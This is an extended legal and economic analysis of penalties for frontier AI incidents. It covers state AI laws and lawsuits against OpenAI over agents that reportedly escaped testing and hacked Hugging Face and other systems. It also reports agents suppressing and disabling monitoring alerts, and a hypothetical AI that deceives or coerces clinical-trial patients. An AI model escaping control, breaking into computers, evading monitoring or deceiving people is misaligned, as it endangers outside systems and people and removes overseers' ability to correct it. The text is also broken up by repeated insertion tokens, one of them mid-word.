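Suppose that in 2029 a large frontier developer is testing a model that it also operates in California, New York and Illinois. The model escapes, disrupts a hospital's medication system and injures four patients. The developer has followed its framework and has never broken any of those states' frontier AI laws. It warns the police within 24 hours and reports to all three states within 72 hours.

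This is a critical safety incident because a loss of control caused bodily injury, but the developer owes no penalty. Each later row of the table changes one part of the scenario and gives the maximum penalty for a first violation.

| Change to the facts | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The escape injures 400 patients | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The developer reports to the states on day ten | $0 | $1m | $1m |
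| It never reports to the states | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| It skipped a containment check that its framework promised | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| It skipped a check that its framework never mentioned | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It had knowingly misled the public about its management of catastrophic risk | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| It skipped its annual audit | $0 | $0 | $1m |

Whether a penalty is due does not depend on the number of victims. A developer that carelessly skips a containment check faces penalties of up to $3 million across the three states if it had promised the check in its framework, but no penalty if it had not.

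The day-ten report meets California's 15-day deadline but misses the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour period can start once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses a similar test. In California, a developer that investigates slowly can argue that it hadn't yet discovered the incident.

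If nobody is hurt, the developer would have to report the escape only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage, or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A near miss that costs the public millions could therefore go unreported without any violation.

The result could differ in Europe if the Commission found that the developer negligently failed to reduce a systemic risk. The patients' injuries would have met SB 1047's harm requirement, so that bill would also have made the developer's level of care relevant, which the state laws do not. The state would still have had to prove a violation, such as inadequate safeguards.

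If the same escape happened in 2027, Illinois probably could not penalize the skipped containment check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties start only in January 2028. The act sets no later date for incident reporting, so that duty appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, as Alston & Bird notes. It was the only one of the four penalty schemes in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026. New York and Illinois cannot have penalized anyone yet, because their laws do not take effect until January 2027.

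A penalty for failing to report that incident looks unlikely because a state emergency official told legislators that it did not meet the reporting threshold. The attorney general could still argue that OpenAI departed from its framework, a claim that would not require a critical safety incident. California's suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties, but the reported claims centre on public nuisance and unfair competition. It is unclear whether the attorney general has pursued any other developer under SB 53.

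Any penalty under SB 53 will probably become public, because only a court can impose one. Violations that never reach court will be much harder for the public to discover. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 will not name the developers.

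## Can older consumer and nuisance laws penalise an AI incident?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under two laws that long predate AI. The Unfair Competition Law, from the 1930s, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law dates from 1872, and governments have mostly used it against problems such as pollution and blocked roads. Neither law requires a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage, so the state doesn't have to prove that a critical safety incident took place. But the penalties for unfair competition are small unless a court counts many violations, and judges disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies.

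### The two claims in *People v. OpenAI*

The state filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

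Under the law's ban on unlawful practices, the state can treat a business's breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. Here the state points to agents that entered other organizations' systems without permission, including software repositories, websites and government databases. The 80 incidents are not necessarily all break-ins of this kind. IBTimes UK notes that the figure covers incidents OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and an agent can escape from a test without breaking into anyone else's computers.

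In its nuisance claim, California alleges that OpenAI's testing still threatens any computer connected to the internet, and it relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. These publications may be good evidence, but using them against OpenAI could lead other developers to publish less.

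The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks $2,500 per proven violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged conduct. Those profits may be hard to identify, because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. The state would have an easier argument about customers who paid for ChatGPT after reading misleading safety promises.

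In its press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to the public having to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The reported remedies would not repay that cost. By statute, the county and the state split the penalties in an attorney general's case and must spend them on enforcing consumer protection laws.

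OpenAI says the state has singled it out over an industry-wide problem, and points to its published reports, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Other companies' practices support the claim that the problem is industry-wide. METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers monitor models under test mainly with other AI systems, or restrain them with written instructions (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

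A company can't defeat either claim just by showing that its rivals did the same thing. But the Unfair Competition Law requires judges to consider how wilful, serious and persistent the misconduct was, so this evidence could lower the penalty. The new safeguards may be more useful to OpenAI because, if they work, it can argue that there is no longer a nuisance for a court to end.

No ruling on either claim has been reported. On November 22, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

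### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on ending public nuisances. None of the press accounts mentions a claim for SB 53 penalties.

SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because the unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of it, as on a breach of any other law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles one of the act's offences, departing from a published safety framework. The allegation would not be enough to show that offence if the policies were unpublished or unrelated to catastrophic risk.

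The state may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 because the older law lets it challenge statements about ordinary security. SB 53 covers only statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its framework. The older law also lets a court order changes to OpenAI's testing, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention such orders. Money is unlikely to explain the choice, because the maximum for one SB 53 violation is $1 million, and the state would need 200 violations by both defendants to reach that under the older law. If OpenAI's files later reveal a breach of its framework, the state could ask to add an SB 53 claim.

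### What counts as one violation?

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty for each violation but doesn't define a violation. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the salesmen made false statements, regardless of how many false statements that person heard. Later courts have adapted the count to the facts, considering the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct.

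The most useful recent example is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge found that the company had hidden serious risks from doctors and patients. He counted 275,195 violations of two consumer laws and imposed a civil penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million.

The California Court of Appeal accepted most of this count, which consisted largely of copies of the product's instructions and printed marketing. But it struck out about $42 million in penalties for conversations with doctors, lunches and health fairs. The state had shown that these events took place, but for most of them it had not shown what the company's representatives said.

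The choice of unit would matter just as much in the OpenAI case. The table multiplies several possible violation counts by $2,500 and then by two defendants. It assumes that the state proves every violation against both and that the judge imposes the maximum.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
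| Each agent that joined the attack | About 700 | $3.5m |
| Each scan of a United Nations website in a separate episode | 16,500 | $82.5m |
| Each message the agents exchanged | 70,000 | $350m |
| Each reader of a misleading safety statement | 1 million (invented) | $5bn |

The number of scans comes from the National Law Review (2026), and the number of messages from California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

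The total penalty for 80 incidents is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its agents' activity. Counting each scan or message would produce a serious penalty but would be hard to defend, because all the scans were aimed at one organization and a message between two agents doesn't by itself wrong anybody. Counting agents would also be strange, since their number depends on how many copies OpenAI happened to run. Counting each organization whose systems the agents entered would fit the older cases better, but it would probably produce a small total.

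The state has better precedents for counting people who received a misleading statement. If it can prove that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and show how many Californians read them, the fraud claim could be worth far more than the hacking claim. A judge would almost certainly impose much less than $2,500 per reader, and the Constitution limits very large totals.

The *Johnson & Johnson* decision also shows why the dispute over subpoenas could affect the penalty. The appeal court allowed no penalty for lunches and conversations where the state lacked proof of what happened. If OpenAI never supplies the details of each incident, the state could have the same problem with most of the 80 incidents.

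### Public nuisance as a route to money

A government can't recover its past spending under California's nuisance law, but a court can order the defendant to pay for the work still needed to end the nuisance, which can cost far more than a penalty.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten cities and counties sued companies responsible for lead paint in older homes. The trial judge ordered ConAgra and two other companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund to inspect homes and remove the hazard. The companies argued that this payment was really damages. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the fund would prevent future harm and would not compensate anyone for past harm. But it limited the fund to homes built before 1951, since the evidence didn't show that the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

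The companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was hazardous. Proving only that they had sold a dangerous product would not have been enough. It was no defence that the companies no longer controlled the paint or the houses.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a much narrower view of nuisance law in 2021, when it reversed an order for Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards tackling the state's opioid crisis. The trial judge had based that sum on one year of treatment and prevention programmes. The Supreme Court held that nuisance law doesn't cover making, marketing and selling lawful products, and that the company could not control how people used its drugs after selling them. It also worried that manufacturers could face endless liability for social problems, which it thought legislators were better placed to address.

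*ConAgra* binds the trial judge in San Francisco unless another California appeal court has disagreed with it. The Oklahoma ruling doesn't bind California courts, and even under its reasoning OpenAI would struggle to argue that it lacked control. OpenAI designed the tests, ran the agents on its own systems and could stop them, whereas Johnson & Johnson had no control over pills in people's homes. The Oklahoma case also concerned the sale of a lawful product, which is very different from breaking into a company's servers.

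An AI abatement fund could pay for independent monitoring of OpenAI's tests, checks of systems that agents may have entered, and repairs to weaknesses that agents found. It could not repay the investigators who worked on the July attack. The reported remedies in California's case don't include a fund, although the state's request for abatement may allow one. The state would also need to estimate the remaining work. In *ConAgra*, the governments could estimate how many old homes contained lead paint, but nobody has published a list of every computer that OpenAI's agents entered.

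### Does risky testing interfere with a public right?

A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, so a court weighs the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct.

California can argue that a safe internet is a shared resource, since hospitals, banks and government offices depend on it. The court in *ConAgra* made a similar argument about housing, comparing it to water and electricity. The state also doesn't have to wait for a disaster, since courts have long treated storing explosives in a town as a public nuisance even before anything explodes. The comparison to explosives is reasonable if OpenAI keeps testing models that can break into computers and those models keep escaping.

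OpenAI can reply that each break-in violated the rights of a particular computer owner. Under traditional nuisance law, private wrongs don't violate a public right just because there are many of them. The public could still use the internet during the attack, and the damage at Hugging Face was limited. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

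The social value of the testing also helps OpenAI. Developers test hacking ability partly to learn whether a model is too dangerous to release, and they may have to switch off its safeguards to find out. The state can answer that it objects only to unsafe testing, which has little social value if a safer test would reveal the same thing. OpenAI decided to build more isolated testing environments after the attack, which suggests that safer tests are possible, though they may be slower or more expensive.

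A court could also hear about the industry's economic value. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and that OpenAI and Anthropic account for half of the $366 billion in venture capital that the state attracted in 2026. These figures are strong evidence that AI companies are valuable, but very weak evidence that poor containment has any value.

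The state's nuisance claim looks weak if it depends on Hugging Face alone, but much stronger if the state can prove that dozens of escapes endangered outsiders and that the cause still exists.

### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports ten counts: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraud and one of public nuisance.

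Florida sued five OpenAI companies and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It is seeking damages, surrender of profits, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). As in California, the total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

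On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order lasting while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. As evidence, Florida cites the attack on Hugging Face, the hacking of RubyGems (a library of shared software), the Australian breach, and attempts to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Florida also wants to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from advertising it as safe, the National Law Review reports.

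Florida's request goes further than the monitoring and secure test environments that California wants. A judge could stop OpenAI from developing any new model until an outsider approved its safeguards, even though no court has yet found that the company broke the law. OpenAI could object that a June complaint about a chatbot's effects on its users doesn't support an order about how the company tests unreleased models. That objection might fail because Florida's negligence and nuisance claims are broad, but the new evidence fits California's case much better than it fits Florida's original complaint.

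The request is the latest reported step in the Florida case. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on October 14, eight state attorneys general brought similar suits in their own courts over ChatGPT's design and marketing. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

### A nonprofit's suit over the same attack

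On September 29, seven weeks before California sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not suing. LASST wants a court order that bars OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, and a private group can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

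Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a nonprofit's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else's computer to be accessed. The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

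The 2026 law removes one defence but doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can argue that it knew it was running a test but not that the agents would attack Hugging Face. LASST's strongest response is its timeline. It alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on July 5 but resumed the tests two days later. If that is right, OpenAI had a clear warning before the attack, but a court could still find that the company was careless without finding that it acted knowingly.

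LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has a fair chance, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer over a similar diversion of staff time. OpenAI could reply that educating people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work.

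OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling in the case has been reported.

### Do these laws make new ones unnecessary?

In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the Trump administration advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry standards rather than create a new rule-making body for AI. It also recommended barring states from regulating AI development, while letting them enforce general laws against fraud and other harm to consumers.

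Supporters of this approach can point to the lawsuits against OpenAI, which California, Florida and LASST could bring without waiting for a new AI regulator. The privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption". But EPIC was praising Florida for suing, not arguing against new rules, and a law can apply to AI companies without being enough to control them.

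Critics of relying on existing law can reasonably point to the dispute over OpenAI's records. California learned about most of the losses of control only because it investigated after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and it says it still lacks the details. A reporting law with a broader definition of an incident could have required OpenAI to disclose the losses of control earlier. The older laws also give developers little advance guidance, since none specifies how to isolate an agent or how closely to watch it. LASST used a new AI law to block one of OpenAI's likely defences, which suggests that even lawsuits based on older statutes can benefit from AI-specific legislation.

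The administration's distinction between general laws and rules on AI development may also be hard to maintain. If Congress adopted it, SB 53 would be an obvious target, while California's unfair competition and nuisance claims would look like ordinary enforcement. But if California won on those claims, a court could dictate how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could then argue that the court order is, in effect, state regulation of AI development.

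## How large must a penalty be to deter?

A penalty deters a developer if, on average, breaking the rule costs more than it saves. The average cost depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. Gary Becker was the first economist to state this problem formally, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published 1968). Later work produced a simple rule that sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability that the offender will have to pay for it.

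### Harm divided by the chance of paying

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) begins with the case where the state catches every offender. A company can save *g* by skipping a precaution, but skipping it causes harm of *H*. Society is better off if the company skips the precaution only when *g* is greater than *H*. A fine equal to *H* has this effect, because the company then skips the precaution only if it saves more than the fine.

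If the probability that the state catches and charges the company is *q*, a charge of *F* costs the company *q* × *F* on average. *F* must be *H*/*q* for that average to equal the harm, *H*.

If an AI agent causes $50 million of harm and the state has a one-in-four chance of charging the developer, the total charge should be $200 million. The developer would then pay, on average, once for every four such incidents, and that payment would equal the harm from all four. If the state charged only $50 million, the developer would pay an average of $12.5 million per incident, and it would save money by skipping a $30 million safeguard that would have prevented the harm.

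The $200 million includes whatever the developer already owes. Suppose the harm consists of $12 million in public response costs and $38 million in victims' losses. If the developer pays both, the penalty should be $150 million. If the free public services doctrine prevents the state from recovering its $12 million, the penalty should rise to $162 million.

This subtraction assumes that victims collect only when the state does. If victims could identify the developer half the time, their claims would already cost it $19 million on average, and the right penalty would fall to $112 million.

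The calculation also changes when the state penalizes a violation whether or not it causes harm, as the frontier AI laws do. If skipping a safeguard has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm, the expected harm is $5 million. A state that catches a quarter of violations should then charge $20 million for each one it catches. At the same detection rate, SB 53's $1 million maximum is high enough only for violations with an expected harm of $250,000 or less.

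### Which assumptions fail for AI developers?

The rule assumes that the state can put a figure on the harm. It can add up invoices for repairs and overtime, but copied data and near misses have no obvious price. Legal costs arguably belong in the figure too. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, describe other scholars' argument that an injurer should also pay the victim's legal costs, because litigation is part of an injury's cost to society. The same reasoning would add the cost of the state's investigation to *H*.

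The probability of detection, *q*, is even harder to estimate. If California is right that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, and the state had no other way to find out, *q* would be about one third and the state should triple the charge. But *q* varies between incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and OpenAI accepted responsibility, so the charge for an attack like that needs little or no multiplication. The multiplier may need to be much larger when an agent escapes for a few hours and disturbs nobody, because the state is less likely to find out.

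Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, likewise argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A state that followed this advice would add the smallest punitive amounts for the most public incidents, which probably anger voters most.

The rule also assumes that the company can pay, which small developers may be unable to do, and that its managers judge the risk correctly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives reasons besides overconfidence to doubt their judgment. Managers may care more about this year's profits than about a later lawsuit. And if several developers assess a dangerous project, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, an effect known as the "winner's curse". A developer that thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it is will treat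 a $200 million charge like a $20 million one.

Finally, the rule counts the developer's gain as a gain to society. This makes sense for a company that saves money on waste disposal. But a developer that skips a safeguard to launch a month early may mostly take customers from its rivals, which benefits society much less. Polinsky and Shavell note that giving no weight to an offender's gain would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

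Most of these problems make *H*/*q* too low, but a penalty can also be too high. Calandrillo (2012) warns that enormous punitive awards can deter too much and raise prices. The danger is greatest under strict liability, because even a careful developer has to pay and may give up useful research. Under a fault-based rule, a developer can avoid the penalty by complying, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model a fine larger than the harm does no damage.

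Legislators can therefore set high penalties for clear duties, such as reporting an incident on time, with little risk of discouraging useful work. They should be more careful with vague duties, since an honest developer might not know whether it has complied.

### Five ways to set the amount

Few legislatures would write *H*/*q* into a penalty clause, because neither number is known in advance. They usually choose simpler bases. The table applies five of these to a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover that spent $500 million on computing power to train a model, saved $8 million by skipping a safeguard, and filed a required document 60 days late. As in the first example, deterrence requires a penalty of $150 million.

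| Basis | Rate used here | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | $1m per violation, as in SB 53 | $1m | Ignores both the harm and the developer's size |
| Daily amount | $1,000, the New York and Illinois rate for disclosure statements | $60,000 | Suits a late document but not a sudden accident |
| Share of turnover | 3%, as in the EU | $300m | Depends on the size of the business, not the danger |
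| Share of computing cost | 10%, as in SB 1047 | $50m | Falls when training gets cheaper, even if the model is just as dangerous |
| Profit gained | All of it | $8m | Too low if the developer often escapes detection |

Only the turnover-based fine reaches $150 million. The difference is larger for the biggest developers. Axios and Reuters reported unaudited annualized revenue of about $70 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes and Anthropic in just over eight. A 3 percent fine would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI and $1.95 billion for Anthropic.

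These are only rough estimates of what Europe could charge. An annualized figure scales recent sales up to a full year, but a fine would depend on turnover the company had already recorded. If sales have tripled since that turnover was recorded, the maximum fine is about a third of the amount calculated from current sales.

Economic theory only partly supports basing penalties on turnover. Under *H*/*q*, two developers that cause the same harm and are equally likely to be caught should pay the same amount, whatever their size. Friedman (1981) concluded that an efficient punishment for many crimes should vary with the offender's income, but found it surprisingly hard to say whether the rich should pay higher or lower fines. The best argument for a turnover-based maximum is the practical one that it leaves enough room for a large penalty when the harm justifies one, and the regulator can always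 charge less.

Computing cost is a better guide to a model's capability than to its safety, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how safe they are. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor, contrasts this with a carbon tax. A flat tax per ton works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage, but a tax on the size of AI models would charge careful and careless developers alike.

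Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make other developers pay the excess when one developer cannot pay for all the harm it caused. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from two of these measures, computing power and revenue from AI products. The proposal is modeled on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to their finances and risk. The formula could divide a shared bill fairly, but it is a poor measure of how badly one developer behaved.

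A penalty based on profit must also account for the chance that the developer escapes it. The developer in the table would have to pay at least $32 million, four times the $8 million it saved, to make skipping the safeguard no longer worthwhile. Because such a penalty aims to stop the conduct altogether, it suits concealment, which has no social value, better than it suits risky research that may be worth doing.

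### Weil's charge for disasters that did not happen

Even a correctly calculated penalty can't deter a developer from risking a disaster so large that no court could collect the money. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller, related harm, so that the developer pays for the risk before a disaster happens. Weil was still advocating this in February 2026, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk (2026).

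His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been sure that a system willing to deceive people would stop there. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil calculates each patient's punitive damages, *S*, as follows:

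*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- *CP* is the patient's own compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury would halve that risk, *EP* is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2.
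- *EA* is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harms.

Suppose releasing the system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, *N* is $1 billion. The system injures patients who are owed $100 million in total, and one of them is owed $1 million. If her injury has an average connection to the risk of disaster, she receives 1 percent of *N*, or $10 million, in punitive damages on top of her compensation. If precautions against her injury would do twice as much as average to prevent the disaster, she receives $20 million in punitive damages. If they would do nothing to prevent it, she receives none.

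The result depends heavily on what *CT* means. Weil defines it as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the system had only a 10 percent chance of injuring any patients. If *CT* is the actual harm of $100 million, punitive damages total $1 billion, but the developer would have to pay them only one time in ten, so its average cost would be $100 million, far below the $1 billion risk it created. Using the expected harm of $10 million instead raises the damages to $10 billion and the average cost to $1 billion, as the theory requires. But $10 billion is also about the most that Weil thinks current insurance policies cover, so using expected harm, though correct, could easily produce an award that nobody can pay.

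**Estimating the risk.** Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to try. Expert witnesses for each side would present their estimates, and the jury would choose a figure. He told Filan that juries need only be roughly right, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. He also argues that regulators who write detailed safety rules need to know even more, because they must work out both how large the risk is and how to reduce it.

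His second point is stronger than his first. If one jury puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, their awards will differ by a factor of 100, and a developer can't plan around a figure that uncertain. Juries may also overestimate the risk after hearing about real injuries. Weil says they should consider only what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but people find it hard to ignore what happened afterward.

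The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways an AI system could be dangerous. The more items an incident matched, the larger the punitive damages would be. Weil considers the formula arbitrary, partly because it weights every item equally and many items aren't simple yes-or-no questions. He would accept a fixed formula from a legislature if someone devised a good one.

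The proposal deters only disasters that are likely to follow smaller, related accidents. Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts both objections in his replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would reduce the second problem by giving heavy weight to *EP*, so that an accident with little connection to a catastrophe would lead to little or no extra charge. He agrees that other policies would be needed for disasters that come without warning.

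This proposal also applies only if someone sues. Hugging Face did not, so OpenAI would have owed it nothing for the larger risk, however serious. A legislature could avoid this gap by letting an attorney general seek the same amount as a civil penalty.

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Calandrillo agrees with Weil that courts should not require malice, but Polinsky and Shavell's well-known argument for a similar approach has not persuaded judges in more than 25 years. Weil thinks judges should make the change but doesn't expect them to. He is more hopeful about state legislatures, which could change the rule by statute and so give developers fair notice. Constitutional limits on punitive damages could still apply.

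*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three scholars who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The practical problems with Weil's formula favour their view for now, but he is right on his central point that a developer who risks a catastrophe currently pays nothing if it doesn't happen.

### Why a large penalty can discourage reporting

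A developer often knows about an incident long before the state does. In the first example, a developer that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of owing $200 million, so it pays $50 million on average. Reporting is much more expensive if it means paying the full $200 million.

The state can solve this by waiving the $150 million penalty for a developer that reports promptly. The developer would then owe only the $50 million of response costs and damages. A silent developer pays the same amount on average, so to make reporting cheaper, the state would also have to charge developers that report slightly less or silent developers slightly more.

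Concealment requires a larger penalty because it makes detection less likely. If deleting logs cuts the chance of detection from 25 to 10 percent, the average cost of a $200 million penalty falls from $50 million to $20 million. The state would have to raise the penalty to $500 million to bring the average back to $50 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a similar approach for decades. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If it had no systematic way of finding violations, it can still get that part reduced by 75 percent. The agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

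The last exclusion would be a problem for AI incidents, because the state most needs a prompt report when people are in danger. A better rule would keep the discount but require the developer to pay for the harm in full.

The American frontier AI laws give developers a weak incentive to report incidents. A timely report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself, but it can reveal that the developer broke its safety framework and can help victims sue. A developer facing $50 million in claims may decide to stay silent and risk a $1 million penalty.

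### Should compliance protect a developer?

A legislature could also reward developers for following a recognized standard. The strongest protection is immunity. A weaker one is a presumption that a compliant developer took reasonable care, which California considered in SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have applied this presumption to developers whose models were certified by an approved private body. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the victim would have had to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care.

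The version Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 omits that presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), treats an audit that follows a recognized standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the jury can still find the developer careless.

The act doesn't require audits, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability. The state has until January 2028 to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with recognized expertise in AI risk. Developers may pay these auditors, but the payment can't depend on the result.

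The clause applies to lawsuits that allege harm, so it could matter in a claim for damages or response costs. It probably won't help a developer that faces an SB 53 penalty for failing to file a document, since that claim doesn't depend on harm.

Rejecting the presumption was sensible. Polinsky and Shavell show that excusing compliant companies works well if the state sets the right standard, but to do that the state must know what precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. Nobody yet knows which precautions make a frontier model safe. A developer with guaranteed protection would have little reason to fix a danger that its auditor missed. The weaker clause still gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, though perhaps not enough if the audit might also produce evidence against them.

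### Do penalties change companies' behaviour?

There is good evidence that penalties can deter violations, although it comes from factories, not AI developers. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this effect came from the regulator's reputation for imposing fines, which also influenced mills that had not been fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

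In *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, Gray and Scholz (1993) followed 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. When an inspection by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) led to a penalty, it reduced injuries at the plant by 22 percent over the next few years.

This effect did not last. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries serious enough to cause missed work by 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. Congress had raised OSHA's maximum penalties sevenfold in 1990, so higher maximums did not guarantee a larger effect. The increase may still have helped, since other changes in the workplace could have hidden its benefits.

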